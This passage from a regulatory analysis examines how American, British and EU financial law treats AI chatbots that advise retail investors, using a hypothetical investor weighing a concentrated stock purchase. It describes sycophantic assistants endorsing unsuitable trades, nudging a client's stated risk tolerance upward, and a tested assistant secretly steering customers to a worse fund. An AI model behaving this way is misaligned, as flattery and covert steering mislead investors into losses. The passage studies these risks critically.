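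The Act excludes publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of several offences, but he kept selling investment newsletters. The Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion because their commentary was not tailored to anyone's portfolio and went to every subscriber on a regular schedule.

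This exclusion fits a chatbot poorly when it answers Dana, because it writes the reply for her alone, when she asks, and can take account of her savings and her plan. Its maker could respond that the same model serves everybody, that no relationship of trust develops, and that she could have found the same facts in a magazine. This argument is more convincing when she asks what a price-earnings ratio means than when she asks whether to spend $30,000 of her $50,000. The argument is weaker still if she has linked her accounts, because the assistant can then see her balances before it answers.

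The law's probable treatment of three possible replies to Dana is as follows:

| The assistant's reply | Run by a broker | Run by a registered adviser | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the company's sales and share-price history | No recommendation, but must be fair and balanced | Must not mislead her | Closest to publishing |
| Praises her reasoning about chips without mentioning a purchase | Unclear | Fiduciary duty probably applies | Unsettled |
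| Tells her that spending $30,000 on the stock is sensible | Recommendation, so the care obligation applies | Fiduciary duty applies | Unsettled, but the strongest case for calling the company an adviser |

The SEC has not settled whether an AI model would have to register as an investment adviser. Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* reports that Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, listed this among the questions regulators may have to answer.

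### The 2023 proposal and its withdrawal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed to regulate the technology more directly. Under the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), brokers and advisers would have had to examine every "covered technology" they used with investors. The term included any model or similar method that predicts, guides or directs investment-related behaviour. A firm would have had to:

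1. test the technology before using it, and periodically afterwards, for any conflict of interest;
2. decide whether the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests;
3. if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

The firm would also have had to keep written records of all this. Disclosing a conflict would not have been enough.

The duty did not depend on a recommendation, which was the important change for chatbots. The SEC wanted it to cover design features and messages that "nudge, prompt, cue, solicit, or influence" investors. Its example was an algorithm that drifts towards investments more profitable for the firm and whose advice then reaches many customers through a chatbot. A chatbot that only reset passwords would have been exempt.

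However, the proposal was about firms' interests, and sycophancy doesn't necessarily serve them. If a broker had trained its assistant to maximise customers' trading, the software would have taken the broker's interest into account, and the broker would have had to deal with the conflict. This is much less clear if the broker had licensed a model that already flattered users because users had rated flattering answers highly. A bullish default learned from ordinary text would probably have been outside the rule. General-purpose chatbots would also have been outside it, unless a broker or adviser used them.

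Opponents mostly attacked the proposal's breadth. SEC commissioner Uyeda (2023) dissented in *Statement on the Proposals re*, calling the proposal "breathtakingly broad". The SEC had acknowledged that a spreadsheet with financial calculations could count as covered technology, and Uyeda argued that even an abacus might. Uyeda also argued that firms would spend countless hours documenting why their calculators had no conflicts, and that some would avoid useful technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* called the plan "entirely unworkable" and argued that it ignored existing rules and exceeded the SEC's powers.

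For its proposal, the SEC relied on a 2010 law that lets it restrict certain conflicts of interest and sales practices. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down separate SEC rules on private funds, holding that one of the provisions the SEC had relied on for the proposal covers only retail customers. That ruling would have threatened the part of the proposal that protected investors in private funds, but not necessarily the part that would have protected Dana.

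Uyeda's dissent also suggested a better approach. If the problem was brokers' interactions with customers that fall short of a recommendation, Uyeda wrote, the SEC should have limited the proposal to those. The SEC had listed such a version among its alternatives. That version would have covered a broker's assistant that encouraged Dana without recommending anything, at least where the encouragement served the broker's interests.

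The SEC withdrew the proposal as of 17 June 2025, along with a batch of others, without ever trying the narrower version. It said that any future action would need a new proposal (*Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop SEC Erases Ambitious Gensler Era Rulemaking Agenda* links the withdrawals to the freeze on new regulation that the Trump administration ordered in January 2025. Because the proposal had never taken effect, withdrawing it left existing duties unchanged.

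### Supervision in late 2026

The SEC now focuses on how firms govern their use of AI. Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* contrasts this with the earlier aim of removing conflicts of interest. The law firm represents investors, so it has an interest in stricter rules, but its description fits what officials have said.

In a February 2026 speech, Daly said that liability worries were slowing the use of AI in investment management but "should not be insurmountable" (Orrick, *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications*, 2026). Daly also suggested that AI agents could one day explain fund documents to retail investors (Jarvis, *SEC Official Floats Using AI In Adviser-Retail Investor Chats*, 2026). By October, Daly was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance (The Professions Cloud, *The SEC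 Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance*, 2026).

In an industry survey, 85% of respondents called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points in a year (Almazora, 2026, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*). In July, the SEC created a position covering AI and examinations. Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, sees this as a possible sign of tougher enforcement of the SEC's rule on advisers' marketing.

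Flattery does not seem to be an SEC enforcement priority. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the agency's enforcement chief is looking for two kinds of fraud: schemes that use AI to deceive people on social media, and companies' failure to properly disclose their own use of AI. The SEC brought 348 total enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, fewer than the year before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

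States can go further than the SEC. Massachusetts imposes a fiduciary duty on brokers who advise or make recommendations to retail customers, and its highest court upheld the rule in 2023 after the trading app Robinhood challenged it. The state had accused Robinhood of using game-like features to encourage inexperienced customers to trade. The same complaint would easily apply to an assistant that encouraged customers' trades.

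Private claims can only partly replace supervision. The SEC says Regulation Best Interest gives customers no new right to sue, and disputes with brokers usually go to FINRA arbitration. If Dana sued the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, she would probably have to rely on consumer-protection or negligence law and show that she would not have bought the stock without the chatbot.

Brokers have begun letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts to place trades. In a June 2026 letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress pointed out that the brokers' disclosures deny any control over these agents or responsibility for the suitability of their output. They asked whether using an agent changes a broker's obligations, when the agent's developer must register, and whether the developer must act in the user's best interest.

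These questions matter because, under the existing rules, an investor could receive personal advice and trade through a regulated broker without anyone accepting a duty to check that the trade suits her. Suppose Dana's general-purpose assistant agrees that the chip stock will double and, with her permission, buys $30,000 of it through her broker. The broker recommended nothing, so it may treat the order as her own idea. The assistant's maker may say that it only supplied software.

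### Whether to extend the duties

Supporters of extending the duties can argue that Dana needs the same protection whoever runs the assistant. If a broker giving her the same advice would have to consider her lack of a reserve, it seems arbitrary that a chatbot company might not. The current boundary also favours companies that stay unregulated, because they avoid the costs and liabilities that a broker takes on when it builds a careful assistant. Foster and Sherman add that many people's agents may make the same trades at the same time if they learn from similar data.

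A duty of care could also cover honest mistakes, which a duty of loyalty cannot. A company that had never checked whether its model was systematically too optimistic would struggle to show a reasonable basis for its recommendations.

One argument against extending these duties to chatbots is that requiring a licence to answer questions about shares would restrict a company's speech based on its subject. The Supreme Court avoided this issue in *Lowe* by relying on the publisher's exclusion, but three justices would have ruled for Lowe under the First Amendment. They distinguished people who speak to the public at large from those who handle a particular client's affairs, and a chatbot can do either from one question to the next.

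Lower courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software. In 2000 a federal appeals court denied full protection to a program that told currency traders when to buy and sell, because its seller had told customers to follow the signals automatically. In May 2025, early in a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. An assistant that explains its reasoning to an investor has a better claim to protection than one that trades for her.

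The other main objection is that regulation could take away cheap advice. Many people don't use a professional adviser, and the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's ordinary savings advice would help many of them. A company facing fiduciary liability for millions of conversations might refuse to discuss investments at all. Dana might then take her question to a forum, where nobody owes her a duty either. To meet the duty, the company would also have to collect more personal information, which some users would rather not provide.

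This objection is strong against treating every answer about money as regulated advice, but weaker against a duty limited to companies that invite users to link their accounts and then tell them whether to buy particular securities. Such a duty would not apply to explanations of index funds but would still cover Dana's question. Registration would not guarantee good practice, though. The automated-advice firms that SEC staff examined already knew they were fiduciaries, yet the SEC noted in its 2023 proposal that staff sent nearly all of them deficiency letters.

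## United Kingdom and European Union: suitability, the Consumer Duty and unregulated chatbots

In Britain and the European Union, as in the United States, a broker that recommends a stock must first check that it suits the customer. The European guidance on this check addresses clients who overrate their own knowledge, and British firms also owe customers a broad duty, the Consumer Duty, even when they recommend nothing. Both sets of rules apply to investment firms, but regulators don't treat them as covering general-purpose chatbots, which Dana is more likely to ask.

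### Guidance, targeted support and advice

If Dana lived in London, an investment firm could give her guidance, which means providing information or narrowing her options without making a personal recommendation. With authorisation from the FCA, it could also give her regulated advice, which is a recommendation based on her individual circumstances. The FCA found that only 9% of British consumers took regulated advice in the year to May 2024.

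Since April 2026, firms with the right permission have also been able to offer targeted support. They sort customers into groups with common characteristics and make a suggestion designed for each group, without fully assessing each person. For example, a firm might suggest a diversified fund to people who have large cash savings and no investments.

Only advice can properly answer whether Dana should spend $30,000 on this chip stock, because the answer depends on her own finances. Guidance can explain what happens to someone with 60% of their savings in one company when its share price halves, and targeted support can point people like her towards a fund. A firm that offers only guidance therefore has to stop its assistant from answering her question. That is hard in an open conversation, because Dana supplies the plan herself and the assistant only has to approve it. A reply such as "that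 makes sense for someone your age" presents the purchase as suitable for her, and is probably a personal recommendation whatever the disclaimer underneath it says.

For most authorised firms, British law counts only a personal recommendation as regulated investment advice. For everyone else, the definition is wider and can include advice on the merits of buying a particular share, even if that advice ignores the buyer's circumstances. An AI company without authorisation therefore appears to have less freedom to discuss Dana's stock than her broker does.

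In practice it has more. The FCA says that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its regulation because they respond to all sorts of prompts and "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision-making". A tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. This test is based on the product's purpose, whereas Dana's problem is what the product tells her. The test could also become harder to apply if OpenAI brought its American personal finance feature to Britain, because it would be difficult to argue that a service that reads users' investment accounts is not set up to help with financial decisions.

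Some lawyers think the FCA is already wrong. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that its position deserves serious scrutiny but accepts that there are legal complications. One is that a company needs authorisation only if it carries on the activity "by way of business", and it isn't obvious how that applies to a general subscription whose users sometimes ask about shares.

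### What the Consumer Duty adds

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires British financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support.

The Duty doesn't depend on a recommendation, so it can apply when a broker's assistant praises Dana's thinking about chips but never mentions a purchase. Under FCA guidance, a firm fails to act in good faith if it exploits customers' emotions or behavioural biases to create demand for a product. A broker that told its assistant to match customers' enthusiasm, knowing that this led them to trade, would struggle to defend itself. If the flattery came with a model the broker had licensed, the breach of good faith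 would be less clear, but the harm would be foreseeable once the broker had noticed the flattery.

The Duty also requires firms to monitor the outcomes their customers get. A firm could compare its assistant's replies to neutral and enthusiastic customers, then check how many customers put more than half their money into one stock after discussing it. The second check matters because a reply can contain every required warning and still leave the customer more confident. The Duty doesn't prescribe either test, so a firm that measured only customer satisfaction might never notice if its assistant was making customers overconfident.

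Under the Duty, customers remain responsible for their own decisions. A broker could explain the danger of concentration clearly and then let Dana buy the stock anyway. She could not sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order firms to pay compensation. If she had asked a general-purpose chatbot instead, she would normally be unable to complain to the Ombudsman.

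### The Mills Review

In January 2026 the FCA launched a review, led by its outgoing executive Sheldon Mills, of how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and an April online survey of 5,026 adults with bank accounts.

The survey suggests that most people don't yet use AI to help with their finances. Among adults who had done at least one financial task, such as budgeting or investing, 16% had used AI to help. The figure was 20% among people reviewing investments. Of all respondents, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT give reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among those already using AI for finance, 57% agreed. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to try it.

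Among AI users, 75% trusted AI to explain things clearly and 71% to provide useful guidance, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. So the typical user knows that a chatbot can mislead. But the experiments with warning banners and filtered evidence give little reason to expect this general knowledge to help when a particular answer is clear, useful and one-sided.

Mills also heard from debt advisers who struggled to correct wrong information their clients had already received from a chatbot. Misinformation can keep influencing people after it is corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. If the same is true of investment beliefs, a human adviser may find it harder to help Dana after a month of agreeable conversations with a chatbot than before them.

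The Review did not propose a set of rules specifically for AI. Mills gives several reasons:

- The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm, apply whatever technology the firm uses.
- Firms and others who responded wanted clearer interpretation of these rules, not different ones.
- The technology is changing quickly. More than 20 frontier models came out while Mills was working on the Review.
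- The FCA can clarify much of what firms need to know through guidance and supervision, without new legislation.

These are good reasons not to write rules about particular model designs, which would soon be out of date. They are less convincing reasons to leave the regulatory boundary where it is, because a principle that adapts to any technology doesn't help if it doesn't apply to the company using that technology. Mills recognises this, and the Review's first recommendation is that the FCA should examine general-purpose models outside its remit within three to six months (by early January 2027), then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave it alone.

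Mills organises much of the analysis around five levels of autonomy, from AI as a tool that a person operates to AI that acts while a person observes. Dana's conversation is at the third level, where the AI recommends and the human decides. According to the Review, this level puts pressure on the boundary of regulation, but the Consumer Duty still works effectively, and difficulties start once the AI prepares actions for people to approve.

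That may be too optimistic about the Duty. The scale measures how much people have delegated, but sycophancy can cause harm without any delegation. Dana would make and carry out every decision herself, with more confidence than the evidence justifies. The Review discusses related dangers, including interfaces that appear neutral while steering customers towards a sale. But as with the withdrawn American proposal, a search for conflicts of interest could miss sycophancy.

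Regulated firms have a different complaint about the boundary. They told Mills that the rules unfairly stop them from offering the personalised help that an unregulated chatbot can give. Mills suggests revisiting the limits on targeted support later, if AI becomes capable enough and makes fewer errors. Loosening them would put more of these conversations under the Duty, which could be an improvement even if the assistants were no better. Mills also recommends a free, public-interest AI service for financial guidance. It would have no reason to encourage trading, but it would still need testing for sycophancy.

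### The FCA's response

The regulator is building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) that the result for firms is no new AI rulebook.

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice, on 19 October and revised it on 1 December. The examples create no new requirements. They include testing results across different groups of customers. According to EconoTimes, firms remain responsible for AI services they buy from others, so a broker is responsible if its assistant flatters customers, even if another company developed the model. It would be sensible to test results separately for customers who are already convinced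 about an investment when they consult the assistant.

Regulating the chatbots themselves has been more contentious. Members of the House of Lords challenged the FCA over this (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*), and in September the regulator was considering a review of its remit (Hughes, 2026, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*). But in October its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, told Professional Adviser that the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Mills's longer-term recommendation that the FCA consider asking for stronger powers. One of those powers would be over the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation.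 The regime looks like a reasonable fit for chatbots, since it could cover recommendations of particular securities but not explanations of index funds.

For now, the FCA is asking AI companies for disclaimers, but it has set no deadline. In a speech, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, called for the disclaimers to be "clear, proportionate and consistent" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*).

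### Who young investors think protects them

A disclaimer could correct a common misunderstanding about protection for investors who use AI. In the FCA's survey of 666 current and would-be investors aged 18 to 40, held on 24 July 2026, 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from the official schemes if AI advice went wrong. More respondents trusted AI tools (56%) than television and radio (47%) or social media influencers (29%).

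The 44% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points if the sample were random, but respondents came from an online survey platform, so the true uncertainty is larger. The bigger survey for the Mills Review, which covered adults of all ages, found similar confusion on a related question. Only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress after taking financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

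The 38% who thought it fine to decide on AI output alone may not do so themselves. Nearly three quarters of all respondents knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check its sources. Some people must therefore have agreed both that sources need checking and that AI output alone is enough, perhaps because they count the sources as part of the output.

Dana could learn from a disclaimer that no compensation scheme covers the chatbot, and she might then risk less money on its answer. She would not learn how unlikely the stock is to double. Nearly all the chatbot replies that Winder and colleagues collected carried a disclaimer, and the recommended portfolios were still concentrated. If the assistant agrees with her forecast and then adds that it isn't a regulated adviser, she can accept the disclaimer and still believe the forecast.

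### The questions that come before a recommendation

If Dana asked a regulated adviser in Dublin or Paris, her answer would have to wait. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, has required a suitability assessment before any personal recommendation since 2018, and Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The firm must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommended investment meets three conditions:

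1. It fits the client's objectives, including how long they want to invest and how much risk they will tolerate.
2. The client can afford the losses it might bring.
3. The client has the knowledge and experience to understand its risks.

The investment must pass all three. It is unsuitable if the client can't afford the possible losses, however eager they are to take risk. If the firm can't get the information it needs, it must not recommend anything. The firm's responsibility is the same when software makes the recommendation.

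An agreeable assistant could go through all of these questions and learn very little, because people who are sure of themselves give confident answers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, deals with this in guidelines that have applied since October 2023. Firms should not rely unduly on clients' assessments of themselves, and should balance them with objective criteria. ESMA's examples replace questions about how clients feel with questions about facts, and they translate easily to Dana's case:

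| Condition | Taking Dana at her word | A more objective question | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "Do you understand the risk of owning one stock?" | A multiple-choice question about how far one stock can fall when the market doesn't | She knows the chip industry but not how volatile single stocks are |
| Experience | "Do you feel experienced enough?" | "Which investments have you bought, how often and how recently?" | Two purchases, both in a rising market |
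| Ability to bear loss | "Can you afford this?" | "What are your income, debts and savings, and what will you need the money for?" | No other reserve, and $35,000 needed for a house deposit in two years |
| Risk tolerance | "Are you comfortable with risk?" | "How much could you accept losing over a year?" | $10,000 |

The answers in the last column are invented to show how a firm could use real ones. In the textbook model, with an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 50%, a $30,000 holding has about a 24% chance of being down by more than $10,000 after a year and about a 20% chance of losing at least half its value over two years. Losing half would leave her without enough for the deposit. The purchase therefore fails two of the conditions, and the adviser can see this without disputing her theory about chips.

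ESMA also expects firms to look at the answers as a whole and contact the client about important contradictions, such as little knowledge combined with an aggressive attitude to risk, or caution combined with ambitious goals. Dana's wish to double her money within a year and her $10,000 limit are a contradiction of this kind. American regulators make similar suggestions for robo-advisers, but ESMA goes further on overconfidence. It warns that people may be more likely to overrate their knowledge when they deal with an automated system, particularly if no human is involved, and asks firms to include questions that test clients' understanding.

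A firm that still wanted to recommend the purchase would have to explain to her in writing, before she bought, why it suited her. The firm would probably struggle to justify putting 60% of her savings into one company.

### Talking a client into a higher risk score

Objective questions are less useful if the assistant has already influenced the answers. Suppose a platform assistant spends ten minutes praising Dana's analysis, then asks, "Since you're investing for growth, you'd be comfortable with some ups and downs, wouldn't you?" Dana, who chose "balanced" last month, now describes herself as adventurous, and the software recommends a riskier portfolio. No one has lied, and a reviewer who saw only the questionnaire would conclude that she has a high tolerance for risk and that the recommendation is suitable.

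In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, a one-level change in stated tolerance moved the recommendations sharply, so the effect could be large. A clarifying question wouldn't help here, because Dana means what she says.

ESMA's guidelines cover human advisers who do something similar. Under the guidelines, firms should guard against inducing clients to update their profiles so that an otherwise unsuitable product appears suitable, when nothing in the client's situation has changed. As good practice, a firm could check for profiles that change too often, or that change in the days just before a recommended purchase, and refer them to its compliance staff. A firm can apply this check to an assistant without having to decide whether the conversation was sycophantic. If Dana's score rises on Thursday and she buys on Friday, but her income, savings and plans haven't changed, the firm has a reason to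 read the transcript.

The order of the questions matters too. A firm could ask them in fixed, neutral wording before the assistant discusses any particular investment, and prevent the assistant from changing the answers later. Neither MiFID II nor the guidelines require exactly this procedure, but it follows from the duty to collect reliable information. The assistant could still ask follow-up questions, as long as a change in the risk score triggered a review.

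Overoptimism can distort answers even to the objective version of the tolerance question. Someone who is certain that a stock will double may readily agree to a $10,000 loss because she doesn't expect it to happen. Her overoptimism then looks like a taste for risk. The questions about her finances are more robust because the date of her house purchase doesn't depend on what she expects from the stock. If an assistant had to rely on only one part of the assessment, the ability to bear losses would be the best choice.

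Suitability also has little to do with whether her forecast is right. If Dana wanted to spend $2,500, the purchase might well pass as suitable, even if the assistant recommending it agreed that the stock would double. Other MiFID II rules partly address this by requiring information for clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. But the suitability assessment itself protects her from a stake she can't afford without addressing her belief about the stock.

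She can also avoid a suitability assessment altogether, because in both Britain and the EU a broker may carry out a customer's own order for ordinary listed shares without one. The broker may also skip the simpler appropriateness test, which covers only knowledge and experience and usually ends in a warning. If an assistant encouraged her without recommending anything, she could still place that order. The broker would still be subject to the Consumer Duty in Britain and to MiFID II's general obligation to act in clients' best interests in the EU.

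### General-purpose chatbots and the EU AI Act

MiFID II's definition of advice could in principle cover a general-purpose chatbot that tells Dana to buy. The chatbot's maker might rely on an exemption for advice given in the course of another professional activity, as long as nobody pays specifically for the advice. A general subscription fits that description reasonably well, but an extra charge for a personal finance feature would not. In March 2025, ESMA warned investors that publicly available AI tools are neither authorised nor supervised and have no obligation to act in the user's best interest.

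In May 2024, ESMA published a statement for authorised firms on using AI in retail investment services. It holds management responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and lists excessive reliance on AI, biased algorithms and poor data among the risks. The existing MiFID II obligations apply in full, so a bank must treat its assistant's answers as its own.

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI across all industries, adds less than its name might suggest. Three sets of its rules already apply:

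| In force since | What applies | Relevance to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | A ban on AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Could cover an assistant designed to deceive her into trading |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for makers of general-purpose models, including documentation and, for the most powerful, assessment of systemic risks | Concerns large-scale dangers rather than one investor's advice |
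| 2 August 2026 | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | She knows already |

The ban comes closest to covering the problem. It can apply to financial harm, and a company can break it through the effect of its system as well as its aim. But the technique must be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive, and ordinary sycophancy learned from users' ratings would be hard to describe in those terms. An assistant with secret instructions to steer customers towards a worse fund, like the one Greubel and colleagues tested, would be a much stronger case for applying the ban.

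The Act's most demanding obligations, which include requirements for testing, human oversight and accuracy, apply to "high-risk" uses. In finance, this category covers assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not investment advice. A bank's AI would therefore face stricter AI rules when deciding whether to lend Dana $30,000 than when advising her to spend the same amount on one stock, although MiFID II would apply to the advice.

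The EU is also revising its investment rules. The European Commission's retail investment strategy, proposed in May 2023, would require advisers to consider whether a client's portfolio needs diversification. It would also add risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses to the appropriateness test, so a broker might have to ask Dana about her savings in some cases where it gives no advice. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a revised package in December 2025. Countries will have time to write the changes into national law, so advisers in late 2026 still work under the existing suitability rules. The reform mainly covers firms that already need authorisation, so an AI company that stays outside MiFID II would not have to ask Dana anything.
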